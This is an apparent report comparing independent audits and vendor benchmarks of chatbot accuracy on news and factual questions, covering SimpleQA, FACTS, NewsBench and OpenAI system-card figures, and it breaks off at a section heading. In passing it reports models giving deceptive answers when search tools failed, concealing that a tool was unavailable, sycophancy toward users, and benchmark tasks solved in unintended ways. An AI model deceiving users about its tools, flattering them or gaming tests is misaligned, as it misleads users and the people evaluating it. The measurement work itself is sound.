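NewsGuard's explanation fits some chatbots better than others. In August 2025 it asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He had not, but six of the ten repeated the story as fact, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The story came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. A chatbot without web search could not have found it there. But Perplexity searched the web from the start, and it debunked every false claim it was tested on in August 2024 but repeated 47% a year later.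 The arrival of web search can't explain that change, though worse search results or harder claims might.

NewsGuard's ranking of the products is almost the reverse of the EBU's. In NewsGuard's test, Gemini repeated false claims in 17% of its replies, the second-lowest rate after Claude's 10%, and Perplexity had the second-worst result. In the EBU's study, Gemini was the worst of four and Perplexity the best. NewsGuard gave each product only 30 prompts, so the individual scores are rough. But most of Gemini's faults in the EBU study concerned sources, which NewsGuard doesn't grade, and Gemini also had the fewest significant inaccuracies in that study, excluding quotations.

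### False claims in 2026

In July 2026 NewsGuard repeated the exercise with NPR, which had also taken part in the EBU study. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, one question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard entered the questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR graded the replies against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

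The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories on average. NPR counted a story as debunked only if the reply challenged it at the beginning, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France because it presented the story as real reporting by the magazine *Le Point* and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

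Three-quarters is better than the 65% in August 2025 and the same as the 75% in July, but neither comparison is sound. NPR described no hostile prompts. It also left out Perplexity, Mistral and Inflection's Pi, which had all repeated more than a third of the false claims in August 2025, and removing weak products raises the average even if the others haven't changed.

NPR made a more useful comparison, with ordinary search, which the broadcasters' studies lacked. It counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story, and an AI reply as failing when it did not challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries did debunk most of the stories, but Bing's did not.

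Google objected that such queries were rare, a fair point that also applies to NewsGuard's monitor. It also said that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links, but whether those help depends on how far people read.

### A replication in Poland

The closest thing to a repeat of the EBU study came from Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa (PBC), a Polish company that measures newspaper and magazine readership. PBC put 60 queries to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, graded the answers for significant issues as the broadcasters had done, and presented its results in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026), an article written for PBC, compares the totals with the EBU's.

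| Significant issue with | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity | PBC average | EBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 57% | 55% | 25% | 46% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 17% | 32% | 8% | 19% | 20% |
| Sourcing | "No sources" | 38% | 17% | 27% | 31% |

Part of the close agreement between the averages is a coincidence. PBC gave Gemini no percentage for sourcing, only "no sources", and the 27% sourcing average matches the average of the other two products. If none of Gemini's answers had a source, all of them would have had a significant sourcing issue under the EBU's rule. The sourcing average would then be about 52% and the overall figure about 60%.

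The mix of subjects also affected the overall rate. PBC tested material from four kinds of publication, and the rate of significant issues was 33% for national dailies, 44% for local papers, 60% for specialist magazines on subjects such as health and gardening, and 67% for luxury women's magazines. The national dailies most closely match the EBU's questions, and their rate was 12 percentage points below the EBU's. The samples are small, so the gaps between these rates are uncertain, but they suggest that questions about the main news of the day may be among the easier ones.

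Markowska concluded that the problem was systemic and not tied to any assistant. PBC's table doesn't support the second claim, since Perplexity's rate was less than half that of the other two. The article gives no test dates or model versions, so readers can't tell whether the products had improved since the EBU's test. It does show that people outside the broadcasters' group, working in a language the EBU had not covered, also found serious faults in a large share of answers. But PBC isn't neutral, because it works for the press and publishes its results as part of the same argument about AI and publishers.

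### Newer products, different tasks

Researchers and journalists have tested many newer products since the EBU collected its answers. The results range from very good to very poor, largely because the tests involved different tasks.

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the University of Quebec at Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day in September 2025 for the five most important news events in Québec, with a link to at least one article about each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reported that they gave him 839 links. Of these, 311 led to an article, 239 were incomplete, 140 did not work, and the rest were made up or led to sites that don't publish news, such as government pages. The chatbots correctly summarised the article for 142 of the 311 links that led to one.

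Roy's open-ended request left the chatbots to decide what the news was and then find it. Many readers want this from a news service, but it is much harder than answering "Is Türkiye in the EU?" The questions also concerned only one province, so most of the relevant articles probably came from a few publishers. His results suggest that invented and broken links were still common three months after the EBU's test, but they don't give a rate to compare with the EBU's.

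The multiple-choice test by Suzgun and his co-workers in February 2026 is at the other end of the range. Its questions came from BBC articles in six languages. Four of the six chatbots scored above 90%, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 90.4% to Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%, with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 in between. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. In earlier tests with comparable questions, the best systems scored about 70% to 80%.

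This is the strongest evidence that the products have improved at finding facts in the news. GPT-5's 16-point lead over GPT-4o mini on identical questions is also consistent with improvement, although the older model's size must account for part of the gap. But scores fall when the task is more like ordinary use. In a one-day trial in April 2026 without a list of answers to choose from, the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13%, and the average loss across all six was 16% to 17%. When the researchers added a subtle false detail to the question, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. One model accepted the false detail 64% of the time, more often than any other.

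Accuracy also varied by language, at 79% for questions in Hindi and 89% to 91% for the other languages. When the models answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and so found pages with different details. Marking fixed answers automatically avoids the differences between graders that kept the EBU from comparing languages, but differences between the questions remain.

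Most of the errors in Suzgun's test also arose at a different step from those the EBU's journalists most often identified. In more than 70% of the errors, the models had found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When they found the right source, they almost always took the right answer from it. In the EBU study, most of the significant inaccuracies came in answers that cited the broadcaster's own content but reproduced it wrongly. Newer models may read sources more accurately. But picking out one date or place is also easier than summarising an article fairly, so Suzgun's test would not have caught faults such as ChatGPT's misleading figure on extreme weather.

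*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) gave three AI-powered web browsers news articles to summarise and had a language model check each sentence of the summaries against the original. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences. The paper describes this as better than earlier audits by hand had suggested, but the comparison is shaky because the broadcasters counted whole answers, not sentences. The browsers were also given the articles, so they didn't need to search.

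Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis studied Google's AI Overviews, which draw on search results. The cited pages did not support about one claim in nine, NPR reported. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages.

The worst recent results concern elections. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that used more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, and Grok's rate was nearly 52%, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI also reported that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome the chance to review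 the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment for the article.

The 36% is the more informative figure. *NewsBench*, Forum AI's paper on its method, describes a rule that counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it and treats doubtful claims as true. One false claim is enough for an answer to count towards the 36%, however small the error. The closest figure in the EBU study is therefore the roughly half of answers in which journalists found an inaccuracy of any size, rather than the 20% with significant accuracy issues. The drop from about half to 36% isn't clear evidence of progress, because the two studies used different kinds of questions. Forum AI's experts wrote about a quarter of its prompts, partly to expose rare failures, and software generated more than a quarter.

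The 90% figure depends heavily on definitions. Forum AI reported that 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media. It counts Al Jazeera as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT, but not the BBC or other state-funded broadcasters that it regards as independent. An editor who trusted Al Jazeera's reporting would count fewer failures. AI models graded the answers, and they agreed closely with human experts on which outlets were state-controlled but less closely on each outlet's source type.

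### No second round

None of these tests repeats the EBU's with current products. The EBU (2025) called continuing independent monitoring essential and said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No second round appears to have come out by early October 2026, and Advanced Television reported that the EBU was still quoting its 2025 figures at the United Nations in July. The 45% figure describes four free products as they were in late spring 2025, so it does not estimate how often today's assistants go wrong. No other published figure seems able to replace it.

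To repeat the test properly, the EBU would need new questions of similar difficulty, the same grading rules and ideally some of the same journalists. Several of the original 30 questions concerned events of early 2025, which an assistant can now answer from a year of settled reporting, so better answers would not prove that it handles fresh news better. The EBU could also ask the returning journalists to regrade a sample of the 2025 answers, with the dates hidden where possible, to see whether their standards had shifted.

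NewsBench is better designed for tracking change. Of its 3,135 prompts, 2,063 stay the same from one test to the next, while Forum AI replaces about 500 each month to keep up with events. If Forum AI ran the fixed prompts every few months with the same AI graders, it would have the series of comparable results that the broadcasters lack. But if those prompts became public, vendors could train their models on them, and the scores would then rise whether or not the answers to other questions had improved.

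## How AI companies measure and report accuracy

AI companies mostly test accuracy with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. They publish the results in product announcements and in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the company tested them. They usually call a false or unsupported statement a "hallucination". A published hallucination rate can be measured per question, per claim or per answer, and the same model can score 1% on one test and 50% on another.

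### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions that each have one undisputed answer. One of them asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno.

People whom OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote the questions for SimpleQA. Each answer had to stay the same over time, be supported by a web page, and have been available by the end of 2023. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. The trainers also looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use a question only if at least one reply was wrong. This makes SimpleQA harder than a random sample of factual questions, so a low score doesn't mean that a model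 gets most facts wrong.

A ChatGPT model grades the replies by comparing each one with the reference answer. A reply is "correct" if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is "incorrect" if any part contradicts the reference, even if the model hedges, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. A reply that names the right footballer but adds that another one probably scored too is therefore incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the labels.

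The three labels produce three scores:

- Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- Accuracy when attempted = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)
- F-score = 2 × accuracy × accuracy when attempted ÷ (accuracy + accuracy when attempted)

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it lies closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would. Suppose a cautious assistant and a bold one each receive 100 questions.

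| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 50 |
| Not attempted | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 80% | 50% |
| F-score | 53% | 50% |

The bold assistant has higher accuracy but gives five times as many wrong answers as the cautious one, which has a slightly higher F-score. A company could truthfully advertise either as the more accurate. Wei and colleagues pointed out that some guessing can still raise the F-score and suggested an alternative that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer.

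Their own results show that models with similar F-scores can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0, but GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions wrongly and Claude only 36%, because Claude left 35% unattempted and GPT-4o just 1%.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models to state how confident they were in each answer. All of them consistently overstated it, although the larger models did so less. When a model was asked the same question 100 times, the answers it gave most often were more likely to be right.

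OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, usually because a question was ambiguous or reputable sources contradicted each other. That is too small a share to matter much here. SimpleQA's deliberate exclusion of questions whose answers change, such as "Who is the Pope?", matters more.

SimpleQA also doesn't show how accurate a model's longer answers are. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long replies full of facts. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 models on 600 queries, asking for the same facts on their own and as part of a more complex question. The answers often differed. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly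 when asked directly but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the long answer a fact came, and correct and incorrect answers tended to come in runs.

Web search changes what SimpleQA measures. Wikipedia was among the sources for about four-fifths of the benchmark's questions, so an assistant that can search has a good chance of finding the answer. When Perplexity or any other vendor quotes a SimpleQA score for a product that searches the web, the score mostly measures how well the product looks up settled facts. It can't be compared with the score of a model that had to rely on its training.

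### Google DeepMind's benchmarks

Researchers at Google published a revised version of SimpleQA, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), after finding wrong reference answers, too many questions on some topics and questions that largely repeated each other. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and improved the instructions for the grading model. The new version still tests what a model remembers from its training.

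Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, with an F-score of 55.6, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. That score alone doesn't determine how often Gemini was wrong. It could mean that Gemini attempted every question and got about 44% wrong, or that it attempted only half and got about 42% of all the questions right and 8% wrong.

FACTS Grounding, also from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model's long answers stay faithful to a document supplied with the request (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). The benchmark has 1,719 examples, about half of them private, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The subjects include medicine, law, technology, finance and retail.

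Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each answer. They first judged whether the answer was eligible, then whether the document supported it. Without the eligibility check, a model could avoid errors by copying one safe sentence and ignoring the request. Using judges from three companies also reduces the risk that a model benefits from grading its own work. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results, passing 83.6% of the time.

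Of the benchmarks described here, FACTS Grounding comes closest to testing for the fault behind most of the significant inaccuracies in the EBU's study, where an assistant cited a broadcaster's article and reproduced its contents incorrectly. But the test gives the model the right document at the start, so the model doesn't have to search, choose between an old article and a new one, or attach a link.

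Google DeepMind later expanded FACTS into a wider set of tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes one of them, FACTS Parametric, which covers facts that many users had shown an interest in. The researchers kept only questions that were difficult for models and could be answered from Wikipedia. They also required answers that don't change over time, so a question about the American president has to specify a year, such as 1995. The subjects are therefore closer to what users ask about than SimpleQA's are, but the timing is no closer, since people who ask about the president usually mean the current one.

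### GPT-5's error rates on realistic prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains figures closer to ordinary use. GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined a fast model for most questions with a slower "thinking" model for harder ones. OpenAI compared the fast model with GPT-4o and the thinking model with its earlier reasoning model, o3.

For the main test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and left web browsing on. A grading model with web access extracted factual claims from each response and checked them for major and minor errors. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims with any error and the share of responses with at least one major error.

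| Comparison | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's fast model against GPT-4o | 26% lower | 44% lower |
| GPT-5's thinking model against o3 | 65% lower | 78% lower |

These figures are reductions rather than error rates. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gave the claim-level error rates behind the first comparison as 9.6% for GPT-5 and 12.9% for GPT-4o.

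Grading open-ended answers is much harder than grading SimpleQA, where the grader has a reference answer. OpenAI had people independently assess the claims, and they agreed with the grading model on 75% of them. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be right, but disagreement over a quarter of the claims is large when the rate being measured is about a tenth, unless OpenAI chose unusually doubtful claims to check. OpenAI doesn't describe in the card how it chose them. The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will tend to affect both models.

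OpenAI also ran two public sets of prompts, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts. o3 graded the responses by listing the factual claims in each, checking them on the web in groups of ten, and marking each claim true, false or unsure. The thinking model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. According to an article in *Nature* quoted by Human Progress, its error rate on LongFact questions about people or places was 0.8% of claims with browsing and 1.4% without, compared with 5.1% and 7.9% for o3.

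OpenAI ran the last of the accuracy tests, SimpleQA, without web access. The thinking model got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong. Judged on accuracy alone, the smaller thinking model was slightly worse than its predecessor, with 22% right compared with 24%. But its wrong answers fell from 75% to 26%, mainly because it left more questions unanswered.

All these tests included GPT-4o, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in the EBU's study. Its error rate depended almost entirely on which test was used.

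| Test | What counts as one error | Web browsing | GPT-4o's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | A question answered wrongly | Off | 52% |
| Prompts like those in ChatGPT | A claim with a major or minor error | On | 12.9% |
| LongFact, people or places | A false claim | Off | 1.1% |

SimpleQA's questions were chosen because models get them wrong, while a model writing about a well-known person can select its own facts and will mostly use familiar ones. Models can also rank differently on the two tests. Without browsing, GPT-4o made fewer errors than GPT-5's thinking model on these LongFact questions but more on SimpleQA.

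### Claims and whole answers

A claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and an answer-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers with 20 claims each, and four of the 200 claims are wrong. The claim-level rate is 2%. The answer-level rate is 40% if the four wrong claims are in different answers and 10% if they are all in the same answer.

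OpenAI's answer-level figure for GPT-5 counts only major errors, while the claim-level figure also counts minor ones. Converting one into the other requires knowing how long the answers were, how the errors were spread across them and how many were minor.

Press accounts often confuse the share of claims that are wrong with the share of responses that contain an error. The 9.6% figure for GPT-5 is a share of claims, but CCStartup took it to mean that about one in ten responses could contain a hallucination. Most responses contain several claims, so the share of responses with an error was probably higher.

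OpenAI later published both kinds of rate for newer models. Aigazine, a website about AI, reported the results from the GPT-5.2 system card. OpenAI had again tested the model on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader that could search the web.

| Thinking model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
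| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

For each of the three models, the answer-level rate is about six or seven times the claim-level rate. A company that wanted to report a smaller number could truthfully give the claim-level rate.

The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Aigazine said GPT-5.2 reduced hallucinations by roughly 30 to 40%. The share of responses with a major error fell by about a third from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but by about a fifth from GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5.

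### Conversations that users had flagged

In 2026 OpenAI's published tests relied more on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May, it said the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations (The Verge, 2026). It also reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous Instant model on "high-stakes prompts" about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Neither percentage shows how often the new model is wrong, because a 52.5% fall could take the rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

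OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists one hallucination test, which uses the flagged conversations. The corresponding chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with its new flagship model on 3 September, also uses flagged conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations, had the new model answer them and measured whether each response contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. OpenAI wrote that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, especially at settings where the model answers quickly. The chapter gives the rates only in a chart and doesn't specify who or what graded the answers or whether web search was on.

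OpenAI warned that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in everyday use, so the test doesn't measure how often ChatGPT is ordinarily wrong.

The selection may also exaggerate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI built the set from conversations in which earlier models had made mistakes, and even the same model might answer correctly on a second try, as ChatGPT did with the Tow Center's *Washington Post* quotation. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing Astra with Sol would favour Astra. The set also leaves out errors that no user noticed.

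OpenAI tested separately what its models do when they need to search but can't. In one test in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI disabled a model's web-browsing tools or made them return errors. GPT-5's thinking model gave a deceptive response in 11% of cases and o3 in 61%. In a similar test for the Astra card, OpenAI counted how often a model failed to mention that its search tool was unavailable, and Sol's rate was ten times Astra's when both used the most reasoning. These tests are useful evidence about assistants that can't search, but they don't cover an assistant that could search but doesn't, or one whose search returns old pages.

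### Which version the company tested

A model's name doesn't always identify the product people use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an update of 6 August, distinguishes between two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. The August version went into ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while the July version stayed in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had optimised the August version for everyday chat.

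*OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the August version of Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant. The article's summary changed this to 68% fewer factual errors, another case of a figure about answers being restated as a different measure. Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna by default, so the result for Sol doesn't describe the answers they received.

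OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the version of Sol from Codex and ChatGPT Work in its comparisons. OpenAI stated in the notes that the version in ordinary chat was slightly different. It ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, where answers may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT, and reported each model's best score at any effort level. ChatGPT users don't necessarily get the effort level that produced the published score.

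### The 4.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra

The same announcement reports an "internal hallucination benchmark", with a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. This is probably the rate at which each model misrepresents its own capabilities, not an error rate for factual answers. OpenAI listed the benchmark among its alignment results and wrote that Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities in its "capability-hallucination evaluation". It also wrote that in one evaluation Astra was a third as likely as Sol to misrepresent what it could do, which matches the ratio of 4.2 to 12.2. If this is the same test, factual errors such as getting the name of the pope wrong would not affect the score.

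*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in a copy made about two hours later, when the page had become widely available. By the following evening, it was back at 4.2%. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. The explanation is plausible, but noise of a few percentage points is as large as the 4.2% itself. Sol's rate was far above Astra's in every copy, so there is better evidence that Sol's rate is higher than there is for the size of the difference.

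Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details about the hallucination benchmark and omitted even the number of test items. The number of items limits how precise the rate can be. With 500 items, the 4.2% rate would have a margin of error from chance alone of nearly two percentage points in either direction. With 5,000, the margin would be about half a point.

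Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores had changed so close to a launch, but he wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise a result. Anthropic did this in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The test was BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic lowered the model's best score for a single agent from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more problems that the model had solved in an unintended way.

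### Anthropic's factual tests

Anthropic treats a refusal to guess as a separate result in its accuracy tests. CCStartup (2026) reported in April that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on four sets of factual questions and counted correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on all four sets but worse than the more powerful Claude Mythos. CCStartup said it couldn't independently verify the results.

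CCStartup's headline gave more attention to Opus 4.7's 92% "honesty rate", which appears to come from MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when a user or an instruction pushes it to. The test is useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a model whose stated belief is that Pope Francis is alive would pass if it kept saying so under pressure.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on a multilingual benchmark called ECLeKTic. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions, the lowest error rate among the models compared. It answered "unsure" on 55.2%, so it answered only about a third of the questions correctly, which the error rate alone doesn't show.

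The summary also covers questions based on a false premise. Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. Of the vendor tests described here, this one is most similar to NewsGuard's leading questions. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

### Measurements and advertising

Readers can check a measured result, at least in principle, if the company describes the questions, the grader and the conditions, and reports an error rate as well as a percentage improvement. SimpleQA meets this standard fully, because OpenAI published the questions and the grading instructions. The GPT-5 card meets most of it. Outsiders can't repeat the test on ChatGPT-like prompts because they don't have the prompts, but they know roughly what OpenAI did. Readers have almost no way to interpret the 4.2% measured for Astra.

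Other statements about accuracy include no measurements of it. OpenAI's reply to the Tow Center, for example, gave the number of people who use ChatGPT but not the number of its links that were correct. According to The Verge, OpenAI claimed in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at determining when to search the web. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing how often the old and new models failed to search when they should have.

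Google objected that the queries in NPR's propaganda test were rare, which is hard to check because only Google has the search logs. Microsoft replied to the Tow Center without addressing the accuracy of Copilot's answers.

An accuracy score isn't necessarily neutral either, because the company that designs a test decides which abilities count. Google DeepMind's model led on both of the Google benchmarks described above when they came out, and OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score in the paper that introduced SimpleQA. These results aren't evidence of cheating. OpenAI wrote its questions to be hard for its own models, and used Claude's low scores to check that they were hard for other companies' models too.

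### What the published figures leave out

None of these accuracy tests produces a separate error rate for current news. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric exclude facts that change. OpenAI's ChatGPT-like prompts presumably included some questions about the news, but OpenAI combined all the results into one error rate. If news made up 5% of the prompts, doubling the error rate on news would barely change the overall rate.

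The tests don't measure whether citations are correct either. OpenAI's graders checked claims against anything they could find on the web, so a true statement with a link to the wrong article would pass. BrowseComp, on which OpenAI reported 91.5% for Astra, tests whether a model can find a fact, not whether a reader could confirm it by following the model's links. Outsiders have measured citation accuracy in a few settings. Human Progress reported that a researcher named Asai told *Nature* that GPT-5 got 39% of its academic citations wrong without internet access. That was about half as many as GPT-4o, but citing academic papers from memory is a different task from linking to a news article after a search.

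Results by language are also scarce. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a separate benchmark written in Chinese, covers more than 40 models and shows that testing accuracy in another language is practical. Like the original, it uses only facts that don't change. Anthropic's 12.1% on the multilingual test is a single average across languages, which can hide a weak result in one of them, like the one for Hindi in Suzgun's multiple-choice news test.

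OpenAI has shown that it can measure a fault in live use. The GPT-5 card reports on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. After testing the model on prepared conversations, OpenAI examined a random sample of responses to real users during early trials and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. For factual errors, it published only results on prepared prompts. A random sample of live answers, split into news and other subjects, would show how often ChatGPT answers questions about current events incorrectly.

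## Why the audits and the companies report different error rates

Published error rates for ChatGPT from 2025 range from about 1% to 67%, even though nearly all of them concern one model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o powered the free version of ChatGPT that the EBU tested, and OpenAI measured it again for comparison when it launched GPT-5. The text of the GPT-5 system card gives only the improvement on realistic prompts, but the rates are in its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. OpenAI had also tested GPT-4o with the web search tool it launched for software developers in March 2025, and the model scored 90% on SimpleQA, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new tools for building AI agents*.

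| Test | Questions | Freshness | Product | Search | Unit | Do sources count? | Grader | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | Which article an excerpt came from | Published articles | ChatGPT's search function | On | Excerpt | Yes | Researchers | 67% |
| EBU, all criteria | Popular news questions | Mostly recent events | Free ChatGPT | Assistant decides | Answer with a significant issue | Yes | Journalists | 36% |
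| EBU, accuracy only | Popular news questions | Mostly recent events | Free ChatGPT | Assistant decides | Answer with a significant inaccuracy | No | Journalists | 20% |
| OpenAI, realistic prompts | Like those of ChatGPT users | Mixed | GPT-4o | Available | Answer with a major error | No | AI model | 20.6% |
| OpenAI, realistic prompts | Like those of ChatGPT users | Mixed | GPT-4o | Available | Claim with any error | No | AI model | 12.9% |
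| OpenAI, SimpleQA | Short factual questions | Fixed facts | GPT-4o alone | Off | Question | No | AI model with the right answer | 52% |
| OpenAI, SimpleQA | Short factual questions | Fixed facts | GPT-4o with developers' search tool | On | Question | No | AI model with the right answer | 10% at most |
| OpenAI, LongFact | Detailed accounts of people or places | Fixed facts | GPT-4o alone | Off | Claim | No | AI model | 1.1% |

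Each error rate in the table measures something different, and even rates based on the same set of answers count different faults. But some pairs of rows differ in only a few columns, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each difference affects the rate.

The EBU's journalists found a significant inaccuracy in 135 of ChatGPT's 678 answers, or 20%, which is close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses in which OpenAI's AI grader found a major error. The questions and the graders were different, so some of the agreement may be luck, but OpenAI's figure gives no reason to think that the journalists were unusually harsh about facts. Most of the gap between the audits' and the companies' error rates comes from what each counts besides factual errors, and from the units they count in.

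### From claims to answers

If every claim in an answer has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 2% of claims are wrong and an answer has 20 claims, the probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Answers with an error, 5 claims each | 10 claims each | 20 claims each |
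|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same answers. An assistant that relies on an outdated page may get five things wrong in one answer and nothing wrong in the next, so fewer answers contain an error than the formula predicts.

OpenAI's chart has enough detail to apply the formula to GPT-4o. The model's responses contained an average of 6.8 correct claims, and 12.9% of all claims were wrong, so an average response had about 7.8 claims, one of them wrong. The formula then gives an error of some size in 66% of responses, which is probably too high, because errors cluster in some responses and responses vary in length. In the EBU's study, journalists found an inaccuracy of some size in 51% of ChatGPT's answers. A claim-level error rate of 12.9% and an answer-level rate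 of about half could therefore easily describe the same product.

Longer answers give a model more chances to be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on conversations in which users had flagged an error, the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If the 23% means that the share of wrong claims fell by that much, about a quarter more claims per response would cancel most of the gain.

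The relationship between the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with a major error varies even for one model. In the GPT-5 system card, the thinking model got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. In the later card for GPT-5.2, the share of wrong claims for GPT-5's thinking model was lower, at 1.1%, but the share of responses with a major error was higher, at 7.3%. Longer responses would produce this pattern, and so would a grader that divided the text into more claims.

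### Whether sources count

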